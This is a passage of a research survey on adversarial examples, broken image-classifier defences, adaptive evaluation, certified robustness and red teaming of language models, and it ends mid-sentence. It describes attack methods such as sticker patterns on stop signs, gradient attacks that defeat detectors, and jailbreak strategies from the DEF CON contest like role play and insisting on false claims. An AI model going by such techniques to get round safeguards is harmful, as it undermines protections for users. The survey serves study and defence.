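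This limit applies to any classifier. The strong feature is wrong in 5 percent of cases, so a classifier that is right 99 percent of the time can make errors on at most a fifth of them. In the other four fifths, it has to follow the weak features. If an attacker reverses the weak features in a case where the strong feature is right, the result looks exactly like a case from the other class where the strong feature is wrong. The classifier therefore gets it wrong at least four fifths of the time, and its robust accuracy is at most a fifth of 95 percent, or 19 percent. At 96 percent ordinary accuracy, the limit rises to 76 percent. In general, if the strong feature is right with probability *p*, a classifier with ordinary accuracy 1 − *δ* has robust accuracy of at most *pδ*/(1 − *p*).

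It is less clear how far this applies to real photographs. People recognize objects well and aren't fooled by these tiny changes, so a classifier that is both accurate and robust seems possible. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people score below the best models on some benchmarks, perhaps because the models use brittle patterns that people ignore. In practice, developers have tried to manage the trade-off. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), Zhang, Xing and colleagues split the error under attack into ordinary errors and additional errors that the attack causes, and designed a training method, TRADES, that balances the two.

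### The altered stop sign

These attackers all edited image files directly. To mislead a car's image classifier, an attacker has to alter a physical object that the camera will see from changing distances and angles. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) tried this in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* by putting black and white stickers on a real stop sign.

They looked for one pattern that would work in many photographs of the sign, taken from different positions and then cropped, brightened and distorted. Their program minimized the average loss for the label "Speed Limit 45", with penalties for large changes and for colours a printer can't reproduce. They let it alter only certain patches of the sign so that the result would look like ordinary graffiti.

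The researchers attacked a classifier they had trained on 17 kinds of US road sign. In stationary tests from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away, it labelled the altered stop sign as Speed Limit 45 every time. They then drove towards the sign at up to 20 miles per hour with a phone camera on the car, and the attack succeeded in 84.8 percent of the frames they sampled. A separate pattern, made for a second classifier, succeeded in 80 percent of stationary tests and 87.5 percent of frames.

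The experiment showed that changes in distance and angle don't reliably protect a classifier. It didn't test a self-driving car, so it did not show that one would ignore the sign. The attackers had full access to the classifiers and cropped each frame to the sign by hand. With rougher, partly random cropping, the first classifier still gave a wrong label 90 percent of the time, including the attackers' chosen label about 70 percent of the time.

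Lu and colleagues objected in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) that a car also has to find the sign in the scene, which is the job of a detector. Eykholt and colleagues answered that an improved version of their method fooled a detector.

Researchers did not properly test cars on the market until years later. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) rebuilt three published attacks, including the one by Eykholt and colleagues, and tried them on four recent car models from popular brands. This time they aimed to stop the car from recognizing a sign at all. They had no access to the car's software, so they designed the stickers using public models. Of 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and public model, 28 failed completely. The other two worked in all three runs. Both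 involved the stop sign and the same car, and one used the method of Eykholt and colleagues.

Wang and colleagues also found a likely reason for many of the failures. Three of the four cars kept a detected sign in memory until they had driven past it, even when the researchers showed it for one second and then hid it for a minute. An attack that hides a sign from such a car has to work at every moment of the approach, so it can fail despite a high average success rate across frames. Making the car detect a sign that isn't there is easier in this respect, because one successful moment may be enough.

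### Why adversarial examples exist

*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) describes the linear explanation as generally accepted at the time, though it argues for a different view. Goodfellow and colleagues had some good evidence for the linear explanation. When they moved an image steadily in the gradient's direction, the wrong answers filled broad continuous regions, which doesn't fit the idea of scattered pockets. Also, when a deep network and a simple linear classifier were both wrong about an attacked digit, they chose the same wrong label 84.6 percent of the time, compared with 54.3 percent for the deep network and a less linear kind of model.

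But the networks are not as linear as the argument assumes. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports exactly where a network's behaviour stops being linear as an image changes. An image and its adversarial example usually lay in different linear regions, and the network was less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. These results rule out the strict version of the explanation. The fast gradient sign method can still work, because the gradient only has to point in a roughly useful direction.

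In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) attribute adversarial examples to patterns in photographs that help predict the label but that people can't see and an attacker can easily reverse. For a task with labels *y* of +1 and −1, they call a feature *f* useful if the average of *y·f(x)* is positive, and robust if the average stays positive when the attacker makes the worst permitted change to each image *x*. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so the network uses fragile features, which are useful but not robust, along with the rest.

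In their main experiment, they took a photograph of, say, a dog, added a tiny change that made a standard network label it a cat, and put it in a new training set as a cat. They did this to every image, so the whole set looked mislabelled to a person. Then they trained a new network on this set and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

| How the researchers chose the wrong labels | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a simplified ImageNet |
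|---|---|---|
| No wrong labels (ordinary training set) | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| At random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| By a fixed rule, such as every dog becoming a cat | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 would score 10 percent. The last row is more convincing, although its figures are lower. With random labels, the tiny changes might leave slight traces of the new class's visible features, and a follow-up by Gabriel Goh found a small effect of this kind. Under the fixed rule, a network that learned from the visible features would call real dogs cats and score close to zero, so the 43.7 percent must come from patterns in the added changes that also occur in real photographs.

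This account also explains transfer, since two networks trained on similar data will pick up similar fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues compared five network designs and found that adversarial examples made for the original network most often fooled the designs that learned most from the mislabelled set. But fragile features don't explain every adversarial example, and they acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that don't use such features.

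Gorton and Lewis wrote in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) that there was still "no widely accepted explanation" for adversarial examples. They look for the cause in how a network stores what it has learned. A network that has to represent 100 features with 20 units, an arrangement called superposition, can't keep them all separate, so activating one feature slightly activates others. This interference does little harm on ordinary inputs, where few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many features slightly so that it adds up. In very small artificial networks, more superposition made attacks more damaging, and adversarial training reduced superposition. In a real image classifier, Gorton and Lewis could test only whether adversarial training reduced superposition, and only with an indirect measure.

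In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial task where they could calculate the right answer after any change. When the network had as many internal dimensions as there were classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. With fewer dimensions, the attacks worked, and their direction closely matched the direction predicted from the interference. Adversarial examples transferred between networks 5 percent of the time when the networks arranged their features differently, and 98 percent when the training data forced them into the same arrangement.

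Results on real photographs were more mixed. For CIFAR-10 classifiers with only two dimensions before the final layer, the correlation between the predicted and actual pattern of the attack was 0.89. With ten dimensions, one for each class, it was only 0.16. Attacks still succeeded, so they must have exploited something else, perhaps interference in earlier layers. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability but isn't necessary for it.

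Ilyas and colleagues attribute a feature's fragility to the data and the changes the attacker may make, while Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on how each network stores it. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) tries to connect the two accounts. In a small artificial network with 30 robust and 70 fragile features, adversarial training discarded exactly the 70 fragile ones, which left fewer features to crowd together. At two of the four settings, ordinary training kept all 100. However, Elimadi made the 70 features fragile by giving them a signal 30 times weaker than the others, so the result may not apply to the fragile patterns in photographs.

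The mislabelling experiment still seems the best single piece of evidence, because it used real photographs and few people would have predicted the result. It is also compatible with much of the linear argument, which explains how tiny changes accumulate but not why they make a network choose one particular wrong class.

### Why the subject suited universities

Anyone who wanted to know what a network had learned had a reason to study adversarial examples, even if they didn't care about security. Goodfellow and colleagues compared the networks to a "Potemkin village", impressive on ordinary data but exposed as a fake on other inputs.

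The work was also easy to start. MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet were public and already familiar to people in machine learning, whereas Lowd and Meek had relied on Hotmail users' messages. The basic attack took one gradient calculation per image. *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) describes software that reduced it to a single command. Research on real products took far more work. Wang and colleagues had to borrow or rent cars and reconstruct attacks whose code nobody had released, and they could run each test only three times.

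Finally, once researchers agree on a dataset and a limit *ε*, they can score a defence with a single number, robust accuracy, that others can try to beat. Mądry and colleagues published their code and invited other researchers to attack their networks. A 2018 contest at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, drew about 2,000 submissions. Zhang and colleagues won with an entry based on TRADES. The average change needed to fool their model was 11.41 percent larger than for the runner-up's.

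The score was convenient partly because it left out most of what a real attacker can do. A vandal with stickers has no reason to keep every pixel within 8 brightness levels of the original. Tsipras and colleagues note that the right set of permitted changes depends on the application, and Mądry and colleagues left better measures of visual similarity to future research. But small pixel changes were easy to define and compare, so much of the new research focused on them.

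## Failed defences and the rules for testing a model under attack

Once researchers had a standard score for robustness, they could publish a defence by showing that known attacks no longer did much damage. But an opponent who knows about a defence can design a new attack for it, called an adaptive attack. Between 2017 and 2020, three studies used adaptive attacks to re-examine 32 published defences, and the original claims held for only two. The studies were *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017), *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) and *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020).

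| Study | Defences tested | Kept their claims | Why the defences had looked sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | 10 | 0 | The original tests used weak attacks that ignored the defence |
| Athalye and colleagues | 9 | 2 | Strong attacks failed because they had no useful gradient to follow |
| Tramèr and colleagues | 13 | 0 | The original tests were mostly adaptive, but badly matched to the defence |

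### Detectors that had faced only weak attacks

By 2017 most attempts to make networks classify adversarial examples correctly had failed, so researchers tried to detect and reject such images instead. Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers.

One detector was a second neural network that took the classifier's internal values as input. It had caught 99 percent of the adversarial examples made by simple methods such as the fast gradient sign method. Carlini and Wagner first tried a stronger attack that was not designed to evade the detector. The best version of the detector they could train caught 81 percent of the resulting images and also rejected 28 percent of ordinary ones.

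They then made the attack adaptive by combining the classifier and the detector into one function with eleven possible outputs: the ten ordinary classes and "adversarial". Any image that this function puts in a wrong ordinary class has fooled both parts, so an attacker can search for one with the usual gradient methods. The attack defeated the detector completely, using changes that were 34 percent larger than before but still invisible.

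Other detectors relied on a quirk of the MNIST digits. One used a statistical difference between ordinary and attacked digits, which Carlini and Wagner traced to the edges of the images. MNIST digits are centred in the frame, so the border pixels are almost always exactly zero, and a typical attack changes them slightly. The difference disappeared on the CIFAR-10 photographs. Even on MNIST, an attacker could avoid detection by not changing the features the detector used.

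The best of the ten detectors ran the classifier 30 times with randomly chosen units switched off, and rejected images on which the answers varied too much. Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack failed because the detector still caught 60 percent of the images. If they had stopped there, they would have reported that the defence worked. They then searched for images that fooled many of the randomly reduced networks at once, and succeeded 98 percent of the time. On CIFAR-10 this took changes about five times as large, though still imperceptible. They considered this the only detector "not completely broken".

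### Defences that hid the gradient

Athalye and colleagues examined the nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Many had been tested against attacks that take many gradient steps, such as projected gradient descent. But seven of the nine disrupted the gradient, so the standard attacks could not find adversarial examples that still existed. Athalye and colleagues call this effect obfuscated gradients and found three causes: operations such as rounding that have no useful gradient, randomness, and very long chains of computation in which the gradient shrinks to nothing or explodes.

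Thermometer encoding is an example of the first. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change to the pixel usually leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient is zero. Combined with adversarial training, the defence had a reported robust accuracy of 80 percent on CIFAR-10 under a white-box attack.

The original results already suggested that the white-box attack was too weak. A black-box attack, using adversarial examples made on a different model, reduced accuracy to 67 percent. The white-box attack did less damage, even though a white-box attacker can do anything a black-box attacker can. Athalye and colleagues ran the real encoding to get the network's answer but used a smooth approximation of it to calculate the gradient, which reduced accuracy to 30 percent. The network of Mądry and colleagues, which used adversarial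 training without the encoding, kept 47 percent accuracy under their attacks, so the encoding had made the network less robust.

A second defence randomly resized and padded each image before classifying it. Its designers thought an attack covering many of the random choices was computationally impossible, and the classifier kept 32.8 percent accuracy in their strongest test. Athalye and colleagues reduced its accuracy to zero by averaging the gradient over a sample of the choices.

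Six of the seven defences failed completely. The seventh, which used a generative network to clean up digits before classifying them, failed 45 percent of the time. The two defences whose claims held up both used adversarial training. One of them had claimed only 16 percent accuracy, against changes half the usual size. A defence can survive re-examination because its designers tested it honestly, even if it offers little protection.

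### Adaptive tests that fell short

These studies changed how researchers tested their defences. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of defence papers that included an adaptive attack rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They chose thirteen recent defences from the main machine learning conferences and found every one weaker than its designers had reported.

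Many designers had reused an adaptive attack that someone else had built for a different defence. Others had chosen a poor goal for their attack. Tramèr and colleagues initially expected one such defence to hold because its designers "seemed to have done everything right". It used a separate detector for each class and accepted an image only if the detector for the predicted class accepted it. The designers' own attack tried to fool the detectors for all the wrong classes, although fooling one was enough. This wasted much of the change it could make to the image. When Tramèr and colleagues targeted one class at a time, robust accuracy fell from 30 to 11 percent. For a second version of the defence, it fell from 55 to 37 percent, so some of that version's robustness was real.

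Another defence made the network's output jump erratically as the image changed, to deprive attackers of a useful gradient. With adversarial training added, its reported accuracy under attack was 50 percent. Tramèr and colleagues reduced this to 0.16 percent by estimating the overall slope around each image from 20,000 random variations.

In a third case, the designers' code left out a standard step of projected gradient descent. Their results showed signs of the error, because two versions of the attack succeeded 8.5 and 32 percent of the time, though they normally perform almost equally well.

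Tramèr and colleagues picked the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so their failures don't give a failure rate for defences in general. The ICLR sample is better for estimating that rate because it includes every accepted paper of a defined kind. Nicholas Carlini is an author of all three studies, so they are not fully independent. But all three teams released their code, and the designers of twelve of the thirteen defences confirmed the results.

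### The rules

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, turned the lessons of the first two studies into a checklist.

The first rule is to state a threat model, which should assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. Cryptographers have long made the same assumption, known as Kerckhoffs' principle, and keep only a small, easily replaced key secret while the design is public. Random numbers drawn afresh for each image can serve as such a key, but a fixed secret quantity added to every output can't, because an attacker can work it out from a few queries. Critics must also stay within the threat model. If a defence is claimed to resist changes of up to 8 brightness levels, beating it with changes of 20 doesn't refute the claim.

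The designers should then do their best to break their own defence with adaptive attacks. Several simple checks can show whether an attack is working properly:

- An attack with many steps should do more damage than one with a single step.
- A white-box attack should do more damage than a black-box attack.
- Larger permitted changes should do more damage, and unlimited changes should defeat any classifier.
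- Random noise should not find errors that the gradient attack misses.
- Doubling the number of steps should make little difference, since otherwise the attack stopped too early.

The 67 percent result for thermometer encoding failed the second check.

Designers should also count an image as misclassified if any of their attacks fools the classifier on it. Suppose one attack fools the classifier on images 1 to 30 out of 100, and another fools it on images 21 to 50. Each attack alone leaves 70 percent accuracy. But an attacker can use whichever works on a given image, so the robust accuracy is 50 percent.

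Finally, researchers should release their code and trained models. Seven of the ten detectors in the 2017 study came without code. Carlini and colleagues report that rebuilding the defences for the ICLR study took five times as long as testing them. The code for all thirteen defences in the 2020 study was public or available on request.

Carlini and colleagues warn against following the checklist mechanically. They expect some worthless defences would pass every item, while adversarial training, one of the strongest known defences, doesn't meet them all. Tramèr and colleagues add that somebody can build a weak defence to stop any given attack. Surviving an attack designed for an earlier defence is therefore only a basic check.

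### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Designing a new attack for every defence takes time and skill. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) proposed AutoAttack, a standard test that needs no tuning. It runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images that the model still classifies correctly after the previous ones. The first two are versions of projected gradient descent. The third looks for the smallest change that causes an error, and the fourth is a black-box attack that uses no gradients.

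AutoAttack's gradient attacks correct two common faults, one of which is a fixed step size. They start with large steps and halve the step size when too few recent steps have raised the loss, then continue from the best point found so far.

The other fault concerns the loss. A classifier gives each class a score and chooses the highest. Multiplying all the scores by 100 changes none of its decisions, but makes it look far more confident. If the right class leads by 2 points in a two-class problem, the wrong class has a probability of about 12 percent. With a lead of 200 points, the probability is about 10⁻⁸⁷, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient of the usual loss then vanishes as well, and the attack stalls. Croce and Hein's alternative is

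loss = −(*z*_correct − *z*_best wrong) / (*z*_first − *z*_third)

where each *z* is a score, and "first" and "third" refer to the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying every score by 100 multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction equally, so the loss stays the same.

Croce and Hein tested more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases, they found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported, and for 13 models the reduction was more than 10 percent. Neither of them worked on the three earlier studies, so their results are independent evidence that published figures were too high.

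AutoAttack was proposed as a minimum test, and it has limits. It was tested on four of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues studied, and it only partly broke two that their hand-designed attacks broke completely. It also can't be applied directly to detectors.

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) used AutoAttack to build a public leaderboard. It excludes defences that have zero gradients, use randomness, or solve an optimization problem for each image, because automated attacks tend to overestimate their robustness. It also accepts results from outside attacks and lists the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found for each defence.

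In 2021 the best CIFAR-10 model on the leaderboard classified 92.23 percent of ordinary photographs correctly, and 66.56 percent when an attacker could change each pixel value by up to 8 brightness levels. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 98 CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench with classifiers without adversarial training. The most robust model scored 93.6 percent on ordinary photographs and 75.28 percent under attack. The best classifier without adversarial training scored 99.5 percent on ordinary photographs, so the most robust model made about thirteen times as many mistakes on them.

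Some of the difference in ordinary accuracy comes from network design. On average, the 98 models scored 12 percentage points below the best ordinary classifier, but only 7.6 points below ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. Robustness is harder to achieve on more varied images. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes instead of ten, the average robust accuracy was 32 percent.

### Defences with a proof

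An attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and calculating the exact figure is generally impractical for large networks. A certified defence comes with a proof that no change to the input below a certain size can alter the model's answer, which gives a lower bound.

One widely used method is randomized smoothing. The program makes many copies of an image, adds random noise with standard deviation *σ* to the pixel values of each, and runs an ordinary classifier on them all. It then returns the most common label. Let *p* be the probability that a noisy copy gets this label, and *q* the probability of the runner-up. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 that no change smaller than

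*R* = (*σ*/2) × [Φ⁻¹(*p*) − Φ⁻¹(*q*)]

can alter the answer. The size of a change here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33.

Suppose *σ* is 0.25, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, and 99 percent of noisy copies get the label "dog". The runner-up can then have at most 1 percent, and

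*R* = 0.125 × (2.33 + 2.33) ≈ 0.58

The guarantee works because changing the image by a distance *r* moves the cloud of noisy copies by *r*. In the worst case, the cloud moves directly away from the region that the classifier labels "dog". The share of copies with that label then falls to Φ(2.33 − *r*/*σ*), where Φ converts standard deviations into a probability. At a distance of 0.3, the classifier still labels at least 87 percent of the copies "dog". The share can't fall to half until the distance reaches 0.58.

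A radius of 0.58 is small by the standards of the leaderboard. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 pixel values, and changing each by 8 brightness levels gives a total change of

(8/255) × √3,072 ≈ 1.74

This is three times the guaranteed radius. A change of 0.58 spread evenly over the image would shift each value by less than 3 levels. More noise would extend the radius but make the photographs harder to classify.

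The program also has to estimate *p* from a limited number of copies. Even if 100,000 copies all get the same label, the program can only establish with 99.9 percent confidence that *p* is at least 0.99993. That limits the radius to about 3.8 times *σ*, or 0.95 in this example.

Carlini and colleagues prefer proofs to tests where proofs are available, but they note that a proof usually covers only a specific set of images. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) reports that certified defences had not yet matched the robustness of adversarial training. The comparison is slightly unfair to certified defences, because it compares their guaranteed minimum robustness with a figure for adversarial training that a better attack could still lower.

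### Defences for language models

Defences for language models had the same problem. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded, but the new adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defences.

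This happened more than seven years after the first re-examination of image defences, when the rules for adaptive testing were already well known. Text defences may also be harder to test with a standard benchmark. An image benchmark can limit an attacker to changing each pixel by at most 8 brightness levels, but an attacker can rewrite a prompt completely, so no similar limit defines which attacks a text defence must withstand. Companies that release language models therefore rely heavily on red teaming.

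### More attacks than defences

One successful attack is enough to break a defence, while a sound defence has to withstand every attack. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (Zhang, 2026) argues that this and other differences between attack and defence have tilted the literature towards attacks.

Zhang classified the works cited in 16 review papers on topics in AI security and privacy by their main contribution. Without duplicates, the reviews cited 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. Eleven of the 16 cited more attacks than defences. In a further set of 21 surveys, the average ratio was 2.15 to 1.

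Attack papers plausibly outnumber defence papers, but the size of the imbalance depends heavily on which reviews Zhang included. One review, on black-box attacks, cites 172 attack papers and 5 defence papers. Another, on certified robustness, cites 19 attack papers and 162 defence papers. Summed over all 16 reviews, duplicates included, the ratio of attack to defence papers is 1.40 to 1. It would be 1.10 without the black-box review and 1.92 without the certified robustness review.

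The figure of 2.15 is probably too high because it is an average of the ratios in 15 surveys, and averaging ratios exaggerates an imbalance. For example, two equally large surveys with ratios of 4 to 1 and 1 to 4 balance out when pooled, but their average ratio is 2.1. Pooling the papers in Zhang's 15 surveys gives a ratio of 1.68 to 1.

The ratio of attack papers to defence papers also varies by venue. Zhang found 2.1 attack papers for every defence paper at security conferences and journals, compared with 1.12 at AI venues. The machine learning conferences NeurIPS and ICML had slightly more defence papers than attack papers, while the computer vision conference CVPR had 4.6 attack papers for each defence paper.

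The numbers of attack and defence papers were roughly equal until about 2015. Attack papers then outnumbered defence papers, and the gap widened from 2017 to 2022, with the largest single-year difference in 2021. The gap appears to narrow after 2022, but Zhang warns against reading this as a recovery, because reviews take time to write and publish and so cite few recent papers of either kind. Zhang also acknowledges that the count reflects what reviewers chose to cite and doesn't directly measure the field's output.

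One reply is that defences improve because researchers find their flaws. The history of image defences strongly supports this. Hardly anyone ran adaptive tests before critics began breaking defences, and adversarial training became respected because it survived attacks that defeated its rivals. Zhang agrees that attack research is essential and doesn't ask for less of it, but argues that researchers have already mapped some threats well, including adversarial examples and membership inference, so another attack there may be worth less than a better defence. If the imbalance were just a feature of early exploration, it should have narrowed as the field matured.

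The reply is most convincing for papers that attack defences, but many attack papers test only undefended models. In *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025) reviewed 53 studies of attacks on models that use tables of data, such as financial or medical records. They argue that researchers should test attacks on defended models too, because results from undefended models don't show how defences would change the outcome. Zhang's count puts both kinds of attack paper in one category, so it can't show how much of the surplus helps defenders.

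The count also doesn't separate defences that work from those that critics have broken. Under Zhang's rules, the nine ICLR papers would normally count as nine defences and the study that tested them as one attack, although seven of the nine defences didn't live up to their claims. All ten papers would add to the field's share of AI research, so a rising share doesn't necessarily mean that models are becoming harder to attack.

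## Red teaming of language models before release

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea of red teaming back hundreds of years, to warfare and religious contexts. In the 1960s the US military called the people who modelled the Soviet Union's behaviour the "red team", while a "blue team" represented the United States. Computer security specialists later adopted the term. A security red team works out what a particular opponent would try and maps the weaknesses that opponent could exploit.

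A successful attack is harder to define for a language model than for a computer network, which an intruder either gets into or doesn't, because a chatbot can do harm in an ordinary conversation. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang et al., 2022) gives the example of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft took down after hostile users got it to send racist and sexual messages to more than 50,000 followers. Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse, but not for that one. Red teamers therefore look for harmful output of any kind, and someone has to decide which outputs are harmful.

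### Using one model to test another

Human testers are expensive and can write only a limited number of questions. Perez and colleagues, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, replaced them with programs. One language model wrote questions, the chatbot under test answered them, and a classifier flagged the answers that looked offensive. Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, wrote the questions and was also the basis for the chatbot.

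In the simplest version, the researchers gave Gopher the opening of a list of questions to ask someone and let it continue. It produced half a million questions, of which 18,444, or 3.7 percent, drew an offensive reply. To find more of them, the researchers showed Gopher some of those questions as examples, trained it on them, or used reinforcement learning to reward it for questions that drew offensive replies.

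With the most aggressive version of reinforcement learning, the model's questions drew an offensive reply from the chatbot more than 40 percent of the time, but 78 percent of the questions contained the word "invisible". Asking the chatbot what it would do if it were invisible worked well, so the model learned to produce variations of that question. A high success rate can therefore come from triggering the same flaw thousands of times.

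Earlier automated attacks on language models often produced gibberish. Perez and colleagues wanted questions that a real user might ask, and their method mostly generated them. In its simplest version, 2.3 percent of the questions were themselves offensive, compared with 36 percent in an existing set written by paid human adversaries. The researchers concluded that people and programs find different failures and that developers should use both.

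The same method also revealed that the chatbot repeated private text from its training data and gave out real phone numbers, including hospital numbers, as its own contact details.

### Paying people to attack a model

Later in 2022 the AI company Anthropic published a much larger study with human testers, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022). The researchers recruited 324 US crowdworkers to hold open-ended conversations with an AI assistant and try to make it behave badly. At each turn the worker saw two possible replies and chose the more harmful one. At the end, the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. The researchers let the workers decide what counted as "harmful". Anthropic released all 38,961 attacks.

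The workers didn't know which model they were talking to. There were four types, each in three sizes from 2.7 to 52 billion parameters.

| Type of model | Safety measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | None | Baseline |
| Prompted | The model first reads 14 examples of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant | Little different from the plain model |
| Rejection sampling | The model writes 16 replies, and a scoring model picks the two least harmful | Hardest to attack overall, but often evasive |
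| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | Training rewards replies that the scoring model rates highly | Harder to attack as the model grew |

The scoring model was trained on the workers' choices between replies, so their attacks supplied the training data for the two defences that worked. The last result in the table is also weaker because the trend with size appeared in the scoring model's ratings, which these models had been trained to maximize, but not in the workers' ratings of their own success.

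People also disagreed about which attempts had succeeded. Three reviewers re-rated 1,000 of the conversations, and agreement among them and the original worker was 0.32, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The highest agreement was 0.55, when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure and left out the original worker.

The nearly 39,000 attacks were less varied than their number suggests. About 50 workers produced 80 percent of them, and some of these workers reused a template to finish tasks faster. Nobody tried to obtain malicious computer code. The released data also contained no attacks that asked the model to play a malevolent character, though Anthropic's own staff found in informal tests that this could produce harmful output.

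### The public exercise at DEF CON

In August 2023, a contest at DEF CON, a hackers' conference in Las Vegas, let the public red-team language models. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (Mislove, 2023), a White House post, called it the first public event of its kind. Eight developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, provided models. Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* reports that 2,244 people took turns at 156 laptops, with 50 minutes each to attempt as many of 21 challenges as they could. The challenges included extracting a hidden credit card number, making the model invent a geographic landmark, and making it get a calculation wrong.

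The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, list 17,469 conversations. Participants submitted 6,384 of them as successes, and graders accepted 2,702, which is 42 percent of submissions (the slides give 45.39 percent) and about 15 percent of all conversations. Participants were trying to make the models fail, so neither figure measures how often the models fail in ordinary use. Coverage was uneven, with 2,350 conversations on the credit card challenge and only 191 on models that overcorrect for bias against minorities.

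The organisers published their analysis in 2024, and OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reprints its main findings. The most successful strategies were hard to tell apart from normal use. Participants asked for a story or a role play, or confidently stated something false until the model agreed. A user who sincerely believes a false claim could get the same result by accident.

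The exercise couldn't show which company's model was safest because the data didn't identify the developers and the systems were not equivalent. Some companies had supplied research models with little safety training, while others had supplied models with additional filters. A later contest at DEF CON had the narrower goal of finding flaws that the model card, the model's own documentation, did not already cover, as the winner of the contest's prize for best single submission explains in CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*.

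### The procedure

Companies vary the details, but the work usually goes through six steps.

1. The developer chooses which harms to look for and which version of the model to test. Broad instructions leave room for surprises, but testers with little time then go for whatever is easiest to provoke.
2. The developer recruits testers. Feffer and colleagues found three kinds of team: chosen experts, crowds and language models. Crowdworkers spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, while two companies reported testing for six or seven months before release. Experts sometimes get a version of the model without its safeguards.
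3. The testers attack and keep records of what they tried. The same prompt can draw a refusal once and a harmful answer the next time, so a single result may not be repeatable.
4. People or programs grade the answers.
5. The developer retrains the model on the failures or adds safeguards around it, such as a classifier that blocks certain requests.
6. The testers repeat the old attacks to check the fixes, and then look for new ones, as an adaptive attacker would.

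In automated red teaming, one model writes the attacks and another grades the target model's answers. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, note that older models often make better attackers because their weaker safety training makes them more likely to write harmful prompts. Grading requires newer models, which judge context better.

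Grading is probably the weakest step. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 23 gave no definition of harm. Only five developed their own. Most of the others took one from earlier work or relied on the grading program to determine what was harmful.

To see how much this matters, the researchers ran eight automated graders on the same 1,040 answers from two small Meta models, Llama 2 and Llama 3, under the same attack. One researcher also labelled every answer by hand. The table shows the share of attacks counted as successful by each of the two graders that disagreed most about the models.

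| Grader | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% |
| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% |

A researcher who used only the HarmBench classifier could report that Llama 3 was the safer model, and one who used only OpenAI Moderation could report the opposite. Most of the other graders scored the two models similarly. The human labels also show no clear difference, though they are one person's judgement, and Wan and colleagues offer them as a reference point rather than the truth. OpenAI Moderation flagged 34 Llama 3 answers that the human labeller considered harmless, and 32 of those were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. The HarmBench classifier mostly missed fake news and fake reviews.

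### What zero failures can prove

Suppose testers make 300 attempts and the model never fails. If each attempt has the same probability *p* of causing a failure, independently of the others, the probability of seeing no failures in *n* attempts is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

A developer who wants 95 percent confidence looks for the value of *p* at which a clean result would have only a 5 percent chance. That gives

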